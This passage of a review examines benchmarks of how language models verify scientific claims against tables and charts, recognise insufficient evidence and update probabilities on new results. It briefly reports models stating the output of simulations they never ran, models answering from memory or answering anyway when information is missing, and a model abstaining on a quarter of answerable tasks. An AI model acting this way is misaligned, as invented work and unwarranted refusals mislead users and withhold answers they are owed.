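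The rarity of marked sentences explains less of the low kappa than this suggests. When both annotators leave almost every sentence unmarked, kappa is nearly equal to the F1 between their two sets of marked sentences. In an example from the paper, one annotator marked 5 of 667 sentences as claims, another marked 6, and they shared 4, which gives an F1 of 0.73 and a kappa of 0.72. So if two annotators mark equally many sentences as evidence and their kappa is 0.30, only about three in ten of the sentences marked by one are also marked by the other. Javaji and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.66 between annotators on evidence, which is probably higher than the kappa because it gives credit for passages that overlap without matching sentence for sentence.

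This disagreement between annotators limits what any evidence-linking score can show. A model loses precision whenever it picks a valid passage that the annotator left out, so the low precision in the table overstates the models' errors. If the same matching rule applies to people and models, a model that agreed with an annotator as well as a second annotator does would score about 0.66. The best model scored 0.47, well below that level. But a score far above 0.66 would mostly show that a model had learned particular annotators' habits.

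### Tables and figures

Much of the evidence in a paper is in its tables and charts. *SciVer* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 3,000 claims about computer science papers, which they have to check against a mixture of paragraphs, tables and charts. Graduate students wrote true claims and then introduced errors to make false ones. Two experts averaged 93.8 per cent accuracy on a sample of 40 claims. The best of the 21 models, OpenAI's o4-mini, reached 77.7 per cent. It trailed the experts most on claims that required knowledge of the field as well as reading the data, where it scored 67.6 per cent and they scored 90 per cent.

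Wang and colleagues told the models to treat a claim as incorrect if evidence was missing or ambiguous. This rule is harmless in a test where every claim is either supported or refuted. When some claims are neither, a model following the rule would count a result that doesn't bear on a claim as evidence against that claim.

SciVer's false claims are edited versions of true ones, so their wording may reveal that they are false. *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by editing the evidence instead. It pairs sentences from 180 published papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine with tables or figures. Annotators checked that each table or figure supported its sentence, then made a copy that did not, for instance by changing a number or swapping two names in a chart's legend.

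The same sentence therefore appears once as supported and once as refuted, so neither its wording nor knowledge of whether the claim is true helps a model guess the label. The exceptions are 88 sentences that appear only as supported because annotators found no suitable edit.

Ho and colleagues also introduced a stricter score, pair accuracy, which gives credit only if a model judges both versions correctly. Random guessing scores 25 per cent, and a model that ignores the evidence and gives both versions the same verdict scores zero. On the test set, o4-mini's pair accuracy was 60.6 per cent. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, was 81.7 out of 100 on tables and 75.4 on figures. On a sample of 80 items, people scored 87.9 on tables and 89.6 on figures.

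Newer models do better. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of them on the dataset's development set, the part with public labels. The last column shows how often a model that saw both versions picked the one that supports the claim.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Pair accuracy (%) | Choosing between versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.3 | 74.4 | 97.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5 | 70.2 | not tested |
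| GPT-5.5 | 84.5 | 69.9 | 97.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.9 | 67.6 | 92.9 |
| o4-mini | 82.9 | 68.2 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.5 | 45.2 | 63.9 |

Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, more than a year after o4-mini, but its pair accuracy is only about six points higher. That difference may overstate the improvement, because Bao and colleagues gave most of their models each table as text as well as an image. Still, Fable 5 judged 87.1 per cent of table items and 85.3 per cent of figure items correctly, which is close to the human scores. The human sample is too small to show whether a gap remains.

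### Comparing two versions of the evidence

Systems in a competition on the same data scored much higher. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two best of 14 teams reached a pair accuracy of 98.1 per cent. All six top-ranked systems exploited the fact that most claims come with two versions of the evidence, only one of which supports the claim. The best system that judged each version by itself reached 73.8 per cent.

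The organisers had hidden which items were paired, but Bao and colleagues, whose system tied for first place, matched them by their identical claims. Their models had already given each item a separate support score, and the team labelled the higher-scoring item in each pair as supported. On the development set, this raised the pair accuracy of a combination of three models from 72 to about 94 per cent, without any model processing the evidence again.

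The combined models' scores offer some support for the elicitation view, because they usually reflected the change in the evidence even when the verdicts did not. Out of 352 pairs, the combined models judged 253 correctly and gave both versions the same label in 96, more often "supported" than "refuted". In 80 of those 96 pairs, the version that really supported the claim still had the higher score.

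This is harder to correct than the miscalibration on EDB-Bio, most of which a fixed adjustment removed. When Bao and colleagues moved the cut-off between "supported" and "refuted" for all claims at once, they gained at most half a point. The best cut-off seems to vary from claim to claim, and a reader checking a real paper has no altered copy to compare it with.

Even with the clues removed from the wording, a shortcut remained, because the development file lists the supported version of each pair first. When Bao and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 both versions in that order, it chose correctly 97 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent when the order was reversed. In the competition, nearly all runs favoured whichever version came first.

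Bao and colleagues examined about 28 of the errors that remain after pairing and found that most involved swapped legends or category names. They consider these swaps undetectable, because the altered chart is consistent with itself, and argue that most of the remaining errors are therefore not the models' fault. But a model only needs to detect that the chart contradicts the claim. Their own system judged 89 per cent of pairs with swapped legends correctly, where guessing would have given 50 per cent.

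The team argues more convincingly that some labels are wrong. In one pair, the edit only made a result more statistically significant, so the claim still held. The organisers accepted the three clearest cases the team reported. The audit leaves out most of the failures that occur when a model judges each version alone, and the organisers think people could spot most of the mismatches without seeing the other version.

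### What a high score certifies

A model that does well on SciClaimEval can read a table or chart and tell whether a sentence describes it correctly. This skill would help catch mistakes in manuscripts, but it is narrower than judging how a result bears on a theoretical claim. For example, a table can fully support the statement that a probe separated lies from honest answers in 95 per cent of cases without showing whether the researchers labelled the lies correctly.

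The labels also don't record how strong the evidence is. Wadden and colleagues tried their system on claims about COVID-19, including one that patients had responded well to a pair of antiviral drugs. The system labelled a passage as support for this claim. The passage reports that virus levels fell after treatment, but it mentions no untreated patients, and virus levels also fall when people recover without treatment. With invented probabilities of 0.9 for such a fall if the drugs worked and 0.8 if they did not, the fall would add only half a deciban of evidence that they worked.

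SciClaimEval leaves out many questions of degree. Its annotators put claims with terms such as "large margin" in a separate category and built the test from claims whose support was unambiguous. CLAIM-BENCH's prompts asked models to rate the strength of the evidence and say whether each conclusion was justified, but the reported scores cover only whether the models found the right passages. SciVer and SciClaimEval lack a label for evidence that leaves a claim undecided, so neither can measure whether models overstate the relevance of evidence. Separate tests are needed to measure how models judge incomplete evidence.

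Supplying the claim and the evidence also means the model doesn't have to find them. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *When Figures Disagree with Text*, gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 31 complete manuscripts to review. In each manuscript, a human reviewer had documented a contradiction between the text and a figure or table. Of 1,445 reviews, 61 per cent mentioned the flawed item, but the models that graded the reviews accepted only 3.3 per cent as identifying the contradiction. The true rate may be lower, because two human checkers both confirmed only 10 of the 19 accepted reviews they could decide on.

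In a separate run, naming the figure or table in the prompt, without indicating that anything was wrong with it, raised the accepted share from 4.3 to 20.4 per cent, so the models still missed about four in five of the contradictions. The results may differ from those on SciClaimEval partly because real contradictions are subtler than edited ones, but these models also had to identify which claim to check against the figure.

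## Telling relevant results from related ones

To measure how often models overstate a result's relevance, a benchmark needs results that are on the same topic as the claim but do not test it. Given such a result, a model should keep its initial verdict or call the claim undecided.

### Experiments without outcomes

The feasibility study by Mohammadi and colleagues comes close to such a test in the condition where models saw experiments without their outcomes. One claim, from materials science, was that substituting germanium into a compound raises the temperature at which it becomes superconducting from 6.6 to 7.1 kelvin. The description lists what the researchers measured on a series of samples but omits the only evidence against the claim, which is that the temperature did not rise.

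The table gives the models' accuracy in calling claims feasible or infeasible, in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Claim alone | With half the descriptions | With all descriptions | With all outcomes | With both in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68 | 67 | 70 | 66 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 52 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 48 | 53 | 66 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 53 | 57 | 66 | 65 |
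| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65 | 55 | 57 | 66 | 66 |

Descriptions lowered the accuracy of every model except GPT-5.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, but the drop almost disappeared when the model was given outcomes instead. The other drops are less certain. With all the descriptions, the error ranges for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok overlap or touch their ranges with the claim alone. With half the descriptions, the drops for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok are clearly larger than the variation between runs.

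Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro-F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.43, more than its accuracy did, which tends to happen when a model gives most claims the same label. That label was probably "feasible", but this can't be confirmed from the study's second dataset because it contains no infeasible claims.

The measurements fit Mohammadi and colleagues' explanation that models match topics, but they don't test it. Every experiment came from the claim's own source paper, so the study never compared relevant experiments with irrelevant ones on the same topic. The instructions also told models to pick the better-supported label even when the evidence was insufficient. A model that recognised the descriptions as uninformative could say so only in a written explanation, which didn't count towards accuracy. Such a model should still have given the same verdict as when it saw only the claim, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop in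 accuracy reflects a mistake of some kind.

Without evidence, the five models' accuracy ranged from 60 to 68 per cent, but with outcomes it ranged only from 64 to 66 per cent. The narrower range suggests a limit common to all five. The extracted summaries may leave out details that settle some claims, or some of the labels may be doubtful.

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama 3.1 models, now old, the results of a keyword search on climate claims from social media. The results were often irrelevant, and the top five contained only about 6 per cent of the abstracts that annotators had marked as relevant. Adding them lowered the models' accuracy on these claims, so the models did not reliably disregard bad evidence. Across the systems in the study, replacing retrieved evidence with evidence chosen by annotators raised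 accuracy by 14 to 22 points, which shows that the systems could use good evidence.

### Evidence that leaves a claim undecided

Many datasets let a model answer that there is not enough information. The significance of a high score on this label depends on how the dataset's makers produced the examples that carry it. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, built several versions of SciFact that differed only in those examples. One version replaced the evidence with a fixed marker, and another replaced it with an unrelated passage. The harder versions used passages that shared many words with the claim, or came from the abstract cited for it, but did not settle the claim.

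They then trained small verifiers on one version and tested them on others. A verifier trained on the fixed marker recognised every undecided example of that kind but none of 54 hard ones that two annotators had confirmed. A verifier trained on unrelated passages recognised 22 per cent of the hard examples but labelled 57 per cent of them as support, because it had learned to detect a change of subject and the hard examples stay on the subject. Training on passages with overlapping words raised recognition to 69 per cent.

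Good examples of related but insufficient passages are hard to make. Annotators checked 250 passages selected as examples and found that about one in ten were ambiguous or invalid, or did support or refute the claim. They agreed fairly well on which passages were insufficient (kappa 0.74) but much less on what was missing (kappa 0.36).

Qwen2.5-7B, an older chat model, recognised 96 per cent of the hard examples as undecided without any training on the task. It did so partly by overusing that label, which it gave to 45 per cent of the test items when only about 35 per cent were undecided. The share of undecided cases a model recognises is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often it also answers "undecided" when the evidence is sufficient.

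In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested models on 300 real-world claims from fact-checking organisations. They first showed the models the evidence that annotators had collected for each claim, mixed with passages written for other claims. They then repeated the test with only the other passages, which they had chosen for the words they shared with the claim. Without the annotated evidence, the open model Qwen 3.5 9B still reached a verdict on 43 claims (14 per cent), and the larger Qwen 3.5 27B did so on 21 (7 per cent).

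The researchers also tested a procedure in which two copies of the 9B model propose findings and a third audits them. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage supplied with it named React 365, a prank website, as the source of an unrelated statement. Both proposers quoted this passage as refuting the claim, and the auditor agreed. When the same model judged all the passages at once, it left the claim undecided. Asking a model to find evidence for or against a claim may make it more likely to report some.

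When the models reached a verdict without the annotated evidence, it matched the fact-checkers' label 63 per cent of the time for the 9B model and 81 per cent for the 27B model. Some of the passages may have happened to be relevant to the claim, or the models may have answered from memory.

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) used short texts about people who share a celebrity's name to isolate the effect of memory. One text reports only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. The researchers asked three recent models for each person's occupation, age and country, and told them to use only what the text states or clearly implies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered that they could not tell. GPT-5.6 Luna gave that answer 83 per cent of the time for occupation, 86 per cent for age and 93 per cent for country.

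When GPT-5.6 Luna filled a gap, its answer was true of the celebrity 98.6 per cent of the time, so a benchmark that scored only whether answers were true would have missed the problem. Promising a bonus for specific answers raised the rate of remembered occupations from 17 to 29 per cent. Warning that inaccurate annotators would lose their place raised it to 26 per cent, even though the warning sounds like a call for care. A reminder that the person might only share a celebrity's name brought the rate to zero.

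Finding a fact in a text is much easier than judging whether an experiment tests a theory, and models do worse on harder material. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested twelve frontier models on 40 cases designed to be unanswerable, with the option to decline. Adding fabricated evidence made the models much more willing to answer, even though it could not settle the question. They committed to an answer 6.5 per cent of the time at one end of the scale of fabricated evidence and 54 per cent at the other.

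### Caution and discernment

A model can avoid unsupported verdicts by recognising when evidence is missing or by reaching fewer verdicts overall. The results of Pavlíček and colleagues suggest that Qwen 3.5 27B did the second. It reached half as many verdicts as the 9B model when the annotated evidence was missing, but it also reached fewer when the evidence was present, 146 compared with 203. For both models, the odds of reaching a verdict were about 12.5 times as high with the annotated evidence as without it. Both could therefore tell the two situations apart to some extent, but the larger model was no better at it, only more cautious. This caution made it less accurate. It was right on 156 of the 300 claims, compared with 186 for the 9B model. The researchers ran both models in compressed form with reasoning switched off, so these results may not hold for stronger systems.

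Recent commercial models show a similar pattern in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a test on Arctic science in which models choose from a list of answers or abstain. With the correct answer on the list, abstention rates ranged from zero for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63 per cent for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised the eight models' rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. Abstention therefore depended far more on the model than on whether the list included a correct answer. A missing answer differs from missing evidence, though, because a reader may know that every option is wrong. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), a clinical test of the same design, GPT-4o did best, choosing "insufficient information" in 38 per cent of cases.

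Models can also abstain too often. On *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained on every task with contradictory sources, but it also abstained 26 per cent of the time when it had enough information, the highest rate among the models tested. How this habit affects a model's score depends on how many of the questions lack enough evidence. The models in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) gave a verdict on about 90 per cent of claims and scored well because few of the claims lacked evidence, though they often failed to abstain on the ones that did.

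Sometimes the software around a model causes the error. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, a small entailment model labelled 978 of 1,025 undecided clinical claims as supported or contradicted. The rule that turned its scores into a verdict compared only the scores for support and contradiction, so a high neutral score could not produce the right answer. The model had given one of the mislabelled claims a 97 per cent probability of being neutral. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced the opposite error. Their fact-checker labelled 34 claims with a definite answer as lacking evidence, although in 33 cases the model had all the evidence it needed. The model itself abstained on 15 of those 33, and automatic checks overturned its verdict on the other 18.

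A single instruction can also make a large difference. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions that its reference material covered only in part. By default, it made an unsupported claim on 71 per cent of the uncovered parts. When one added sentence told it to stay within the material, it made none, and it did not start withholding answers that the material covered. This favours the elicitation view, at least for gaps as plain as these. But *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes models that recognise that a question lacks necessary information and then answer it anyway.

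The undecided label also covers evidence of very different strength. One of the 300 claims in the study of fact-checking roles was that two named men were each jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The relevant passage describes the attack and the prison sentences but does not name the men. Qwen 3.5 9B labeled the claim supported, as the annotators had, while the 27B model labeled it undecided because nothing tied the names to the crime. A strict reader would label both this claim and the one about the prank website undecided, even though the passage about the mosque attack makes its claim much more probable and the passage about the website has a Bayes factor of about 1. Rankings of results by relevance, such as the ones experts supplied for EDB-Bio, preserve this difference.

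### Which findings can be compared

Whether a result counts against a claim can depend on another result. If one paper reports that a drug raises a protein and a second reports that it lowers it, the two conflict only if the doses, tissues and timings are comparable. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tested whether models can work out which findings belong together.

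Suppose that laboratories A, B and C repeat some of one another's experiments under identical conditions, so that a shared experiment has the same true result in both laboratories. A copying accident may have reversed every sign in the records of one or more laboratories, turning increases into decreases. If two laboratories report the same direction for a shared experiment, the accident affected both or neither. If they report opposite directions, it affected exactly one. Now suppose that A agrees with B and B agrees with C, but A disagrees with C. No combination of intact and reversed records fits all three comparisons, because the first two imply that A and C should agree. A reader can only look for a combination that fits as many comparisons as possible, and six of the eight combinations fit two of the three.

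The 48 test cases are larger, and each has a single best answer. Each involves 12 laboratories and 22 experiments, with two laboratories reporting on each experiment. The model is also told whether the records of two of the laboratories are intact or reversed, which makes 24 constraints. One combination of intact and reversed records satisfies 23 of them, another satisfies 22, and none of the other 4,094 satisfies more than 21.

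The models received each case both as bare constraints and as 44 short reports in scientific prose, with no indication of which reports described the same experiment. In one prose version, expected biology favoured the rival. For example, two laboratories might both report that a treatment lowered the activity of a gene that it normally raises. Because they agree, the constraint is the same as if both had reported a rise, but a biologist would suspect that both sets of records are reversed. The rival fitted expected biology on 15 to 21 more reports per case than the best answer did. In the other prose version, the researchers removed this advantage by reversing both reports of selected experiments, which left every constraint unchanged.

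The table shows how often each model found the best answer, as a percentage. For the last two columns, the researchers used the prose that favours the rival and asked the model to look for a formal representation of the problem. For the last column, they also told it that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment.

| Model | Bare constraints | Biology favours the rival | Biology neutral | Rival favoured, asked to formalise | The same, with paired design stated |
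|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96 | 27 | 79 | 44 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 31 | 79 | 56 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 0 | 69 | 8 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 | 65 | 77 | 88 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73 | 27 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 13 | 31 | 31 | 48 |

Claude Opus 5 could clearly solve the underlying puzzle, since it chose the rival in only one case when the biology was neutral. When expected biology favoured the rival, it chose the rival in 34 of the 48 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol changed much less, and its rise from 65 to 77 per cent could be due to chance. On average the Claude models were more sensitive to the biology than the GPT models, but the pattern did not hold for every model, as GPT-5.6 Terra gained 33 points when the biology became neutral. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to develop the descriptions of the experiments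 and to propose the expected results.

Telling Claude Opus 5 that the design was paired raised its success rate from 44 to 92 per cent, although the biology still favoured the rival and the added sentence did not identify any of the pairs. The model could apparently match up the reports but often did not treat them as pairs until it was told about the pairing. The added sentence may also have hinted at which kind of answer the researchers wanted. Zeevi and colleagues recorded only final answers, so they can't tell which findings the models compared.

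They also caution that satisfying more constraints is not necessarily better science. Background knowledge is evidence too, and a surprising report is a reason to suspect the records. Suppose, with invented figures, that each expected result is right 60 per cent of the time and that the rival fits eight more experiments than the best answer does. If the experiments are independent, the biology favours the rival by a factor of 1.5 to the eighth power, which is about 26, or 14 decibans. The rival also has to explain one more inconsistency. If such inconsistencies affect one experiment in twenty, that counts against it by about 13 decibans, so the rival would still be slightly ahead.

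The experiment's prompts allowed for one inconsistent relation, and the rival needs two exceptions. Read strictly, the prompts rule out the rival however well it fits the biology, so Claude Opus 5 was wrong to choose it. In real papers, though, researchers can't promise that only one of their findings is mistaken, and a reader who trusts well-established biology over a single mismatch between laboratories may well be right.

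## The direction and size of belief changes

Most evidence about how much models update their beliefs comes from tests in which they state probabilities, because entailment labels don't record how far a result should move a reader's belief. EDB-Bio is the most detailed scientific example of these tests.

### How EDB-Bio works

Igoe and colleagues built EDB-Bio from three public collections of biological data. Tahoe-100M records how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells. DepMap records which genes cancer cells need to grow, found by disabling one gene at a time. The GWAS Catalog lists published associations between genetic variants and traits such as diabetes. For each hypothesis, the researchers withheld the measurement that tests it directly, gave the models up to 16 related measurements, and asked for the probability that the withheld one supports the hypothesis. To study belief changes,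 they tested every model on 256 hypotheses from each collection, asking about each hypothesis 17 times, first with no related measurements and then with one more each time.

In one item, the hypothesis is that belumosudil, a drug for graft-versus-host disease, lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in a line of bowel cancer cells. The item includes seven results. In two other cell lines, the drug raised the gene's activity, by about 80 and 10 per cent. These increases count against the hypothesis, so a reader has to keep track of the direction of change. The other five results, all for different drugs, showed no significant change. The held-back measurement showed an increase of nearly 50 per cent, so the hypothesis was false.

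Half of the hypotheses in each collection are true. Most of the others are false because the experiment found no clear effect. Reversals like the one for belumosudil make up about a third of the false hypotheses in Tahoe and 15 per cent in the other two collections. Direction therefore matters less to the scores than one might expect. A forecaster who knew only whether each experiment would find a clear effect could classify about 83 per cent of the Tahoe hypotheses correctly, and more than 90 per cent of those in the other two collections.

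Biologists with doctorates ranked the types of related result by how directly they bear on the hypothesis. In Tahoe, the order from most to least direct is the same drug in another cell line, drugs with the same mechanism, other drugs in the same cells, a summary of the drug's effects across all genes, and unrelated controls. The prompt describes how each result relates to the hypothesis, for example "an unrelated gene knocked out in the target cell line", so EDB-Bio doesn't test whether models can spot an irrelevant result without such a description.

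### Low probabilities and large updates

The table shows how well two frontier models did without special training. A constant forecast of 0.5 would have an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.25.

| Model and measure | Tahoe | DepMap | GWAS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AUROC | 0.699 | 0.805 | 0.706 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5, AUROC | 0.686 | 0.805 | 0.765 | 0.752 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Brier score | 0.339 | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.288 |
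| Claude Opus 5, Brier score | 0.338 | 0.292 | 0.202 | 0.277 |

Both models rank hypotheses fairly well, but the probabilities they give are too low. As a result, their average Brier scores are worse than the constant forecast's by more than chance would explain. Only Claude Opus 5 on GWAS clearly beats that forecast.

A likely reason for the low probabilities is that positive results are rare in two of the sources. About 9 per cent of Tahoe measurements and 10 per cent of DepMap ones would count as support. Igoe and colleagues raised the share to half, but their standard prompts did not include this information. The GWAS Catalog consists mostly of significant findings, and Claude Opus 5's stated probabilities there missed the observed frequencies by an average of 0.08, compared with 0.33 on Tahoe and 0.31 on DepMap. A biologist who didn't know how the researchers had chosen the hypotheses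 might also have started too low. But the rarity of positive results is probably not the whole explanation, because telling models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse.

The Brier score depends on both a model's starting probability and how it uses the evidence. To isolate the use of evidence, Igoe and colleagues measured how much each new result changed the model's log-odds, in decibans. On average, every model raised its probability after supporting results, lowered it after refuting ones and changed it little after inconclusive ones. The GWAS collection has no refuting results, so the finding about those comes only from the other two collections.

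The researchers then checked whether the updates were the right size. Suppose a model's larger upward updates average 6 decibans, which multiplies the odds by about 4. If that size is right, hypotheses that just received such an update should have about four times the odds of being true as hypotheses that started at a similar probability and were barely updated. If their odds are only twice as high, a difference of 3 decibans, the slope is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. The model has overreacted, and halving its updates would correct them on average. A slope above 1 would mean it had underreacted.

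Every model had a slope below 1, which means it changed its probabilities more than the outcomes justified. The lowest slope was 0.13, for the small open model Qwen3-30B-A3B when it answered without reasoning. When this model raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.86, the outcomes justify a rise only to about 0.56. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had higher slopes, so they overreacted less.

Some of this overreaction is noise. Models can answer the same question differently each time, and the researchers used only one answer for each number of results. A chance difference between two answers looks like an unjustified update and pulls the slope towards zero. Separate requests may add to the inconsistency. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models about related events in separate conversations, and the models' probabilities broke basic rules of probability more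 than half the time in almost every test. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Noise can't explain all the overreaction on EDB-Bio, though. A classifier that Igoe and colleagues trained for the task always gives the same answer to the same question, and it still had a slope of 0.41.

A model can give probabilities that are too low and still update too much, because the first is an error in the level of belief and the second is an error in how much it changes. Suppose that half of a set of hypotheses are true, but a model starts at a probability of 0.10 for each. A result with a Bayes factor of 2 should raise the probability of a hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.67. The model treats the factor as 4, so its odds rise from 1/9 to 4/9 and its probability rises to 0.31. Its update is twice as large as it should be, measured in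 decibans, but its final probability is less than half the correct one.

Large updates can also cancel out. After 16 results, Claude Opus 5 had moved towards the truth by an average of only 1.4 decibans, enough to raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.58. On DepMap, neither frontier model's gain in confidence was clearly different from zero.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also reports overreaction, using a test that doesn't require known answers. Rational readers can't predict which way their own beliefs will move next, because they would already have made any change they could predict. If a model's high probabilities tend to fall later and its low ones tend to rise, its earlier updates were too large. Reasoning models that chose a series of biochemical experiments overreacted in this sense, both in the beliefs they stated and in those implied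 by their choices. The researchers considered and rejected the opposite explanation for the weak performance, that the models stuck too closely to prior knowledge.

### Individual updates in the wrong direction

The average update can go in the right direction even when many individual updates do not. Igoe and colleagues report the average update for each type of result but not how many updates went the wrong way. The best available rates of wrong-way updates come from much simpler material. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a photograph's caption and a statement about the scene, then added a sentence that someone had written to make the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if a water-splashing festival is nearby.

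The table covers 120 pairs of such sentences, or 240 updates for each model. In the last column, the words "Someone said that" come before the new sentence.

| Model | Average movement in the right direction (percentage points) | Updates in the wrong direction (%) | The same, as hearsay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | 28.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | 26.6 | 6.2 | 9.2 |
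| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 7.9 | 12.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 9.2 | 11.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 16.3 | 19.2 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's answers moved an average of 25 points in the right direction, but about one update in eleven went the wrong way. Some of these wrong-way updates are not the model's mistakes. Jhang checked 20 other items from the dataset without seeing their labels and agreed with the labels on 17. Of the other three, two seemed to have no effect and one seemed to point the opposite way. The model's answers also differed by about 2 points when it was asked the same question twice, so chance could account for some of the smallest reversals.

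Hearsay should normally weaken an update without reversing it. But wrong-way updates were more common with hearsay for every model in the table, by 6 to 11 updates out of 240. No single increase is large. Models may make similar errors when they read one paper's account of another's findings, but this experiment did not test scientific reports.

Claude Opus 5 solved nearly all of Zeevi and colleagues' puzzles about reversed records when given only the constraints, so reversed signs are not necessarily difficult for strong models. Mistakes seem more likely when the model must first work out from the wording what a finding implies for the claim.

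### Relevance and order

Igoe and colleagues compared the size of each model's updates with the experts' ranking of relevance. On DepMap, the updates mostly followed the ranking. On GWAS, the experts ranked links between the same trait and other variants in the same gene as the most relevant evidence, but every model gave more weight to links between the variant in question and other traits. On Tahoe, every model gave evidence from drugs with the same mechanism less weight than the ranking implies. The untrained models also gave too much weight to the summary of a drug's effects across all genes, and Claude Opus 5 updated more on that summary than on the specific measurements.

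The researchers acknowledge that the ranking may be wrong when every model differs from the experts in the same way. In the belumosudil item, the result labelled as having the same mechanism concerns artesunate, a malaria drug. The two drugs share only a broad inhibitor category, and the data list different mechanisms or targets for them, so a model would have been right to give this result little weight.

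A model can also judge relevance before it sees any outcomes, by choosing the experiment most likely to change its mind. The researchers measured how much each choice reduced uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. When prompted directly, models chose first experiments that reduced uncertainty by at most 0.062 bits, compared with 0.023 for a random choice. A procedure that used a trained classifier to calculate the expected reduction achieved 0.155 bits. This comparison favours the procedure, because the same classifier measured the reductions. The procedure was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 when the researchers measured belief in the correct answer instead.

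The order of the results had little effect on the frontier models. The researchers placed the same strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or last among ten. Claude Opus 5's belief was 0.27 decibans lower when the result came first, which by Good's estimate is too small a difference for a person to perceive. GPT-5.6 Sol's belief did not measurably change. Qwen3 without reasoning gave the result 0.69 decibans more weight when it came first.

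Models differed more when results conflicted. The researchers reversed the effect in a supporting result to create a matching result against the hypothesis. Together, the two results should have shifted a model's belief by the sum of their separate weights. GPT-5.6 Sol missed that sum by 0.3 decibans and Claude Opus 5 by 1.6. Qwen3 missed it by 2.9 decibans with reasoning and by 7.5 without, and an error of 7.5 decibans changes the odds by a factor of almost 6.

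*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes a clearer order effect in simulated trials. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the models' probability of conviction fell sharply. Weak evidence should lower the probability of guilt only if it points towards innocence, and the final probability shouldn't depend on the order of the evidence. Such deviations persisted when the researchers told the models to use Bayesian updating.

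### Arithmetic and judgement

A model could get the size of an update wrong because it misjudges how strong a result is or because it combines its judgements badly. Filbry and colleagues isolated the second problem by supplying all the numbers. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein, told the models how probable each experimental outcome was for each class, and asked for updated probabilities after up to six experiments. Without reasoning, newer models often picked the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, their answers were almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B matched an ideal Bayesian reasoner throughout.

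In a harder version, the probabilities had no exact formula and had to be estimated by simulation. Models recognised this but reported the output of simulations they had not run. With access to Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and ran a simulation and came close to the ideal answer.

None of these models is at the current frontier, so arithmetic is unlikely to be the main weakness of stronger ones. On EDB-Bio, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 still made updates of the wrong size when reasoning at high effort. They had to estimate for themselves how probable each result would be if the hypothesis were true or false, which would have required knowing, for example, how often a drug that raises a gene's activity in lung cells also does so in bowel cells. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that judging the strength of evidence is harder for models than applying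 Bayes' rule.

Studies of smaller models find that consistency improves with size. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found this across five families of models trained only to predict text. In *BayesBench*, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave evidence over several turns of conversation to seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models accumulated the evidence better, and their updates occasionally matched the Bayesian answer.

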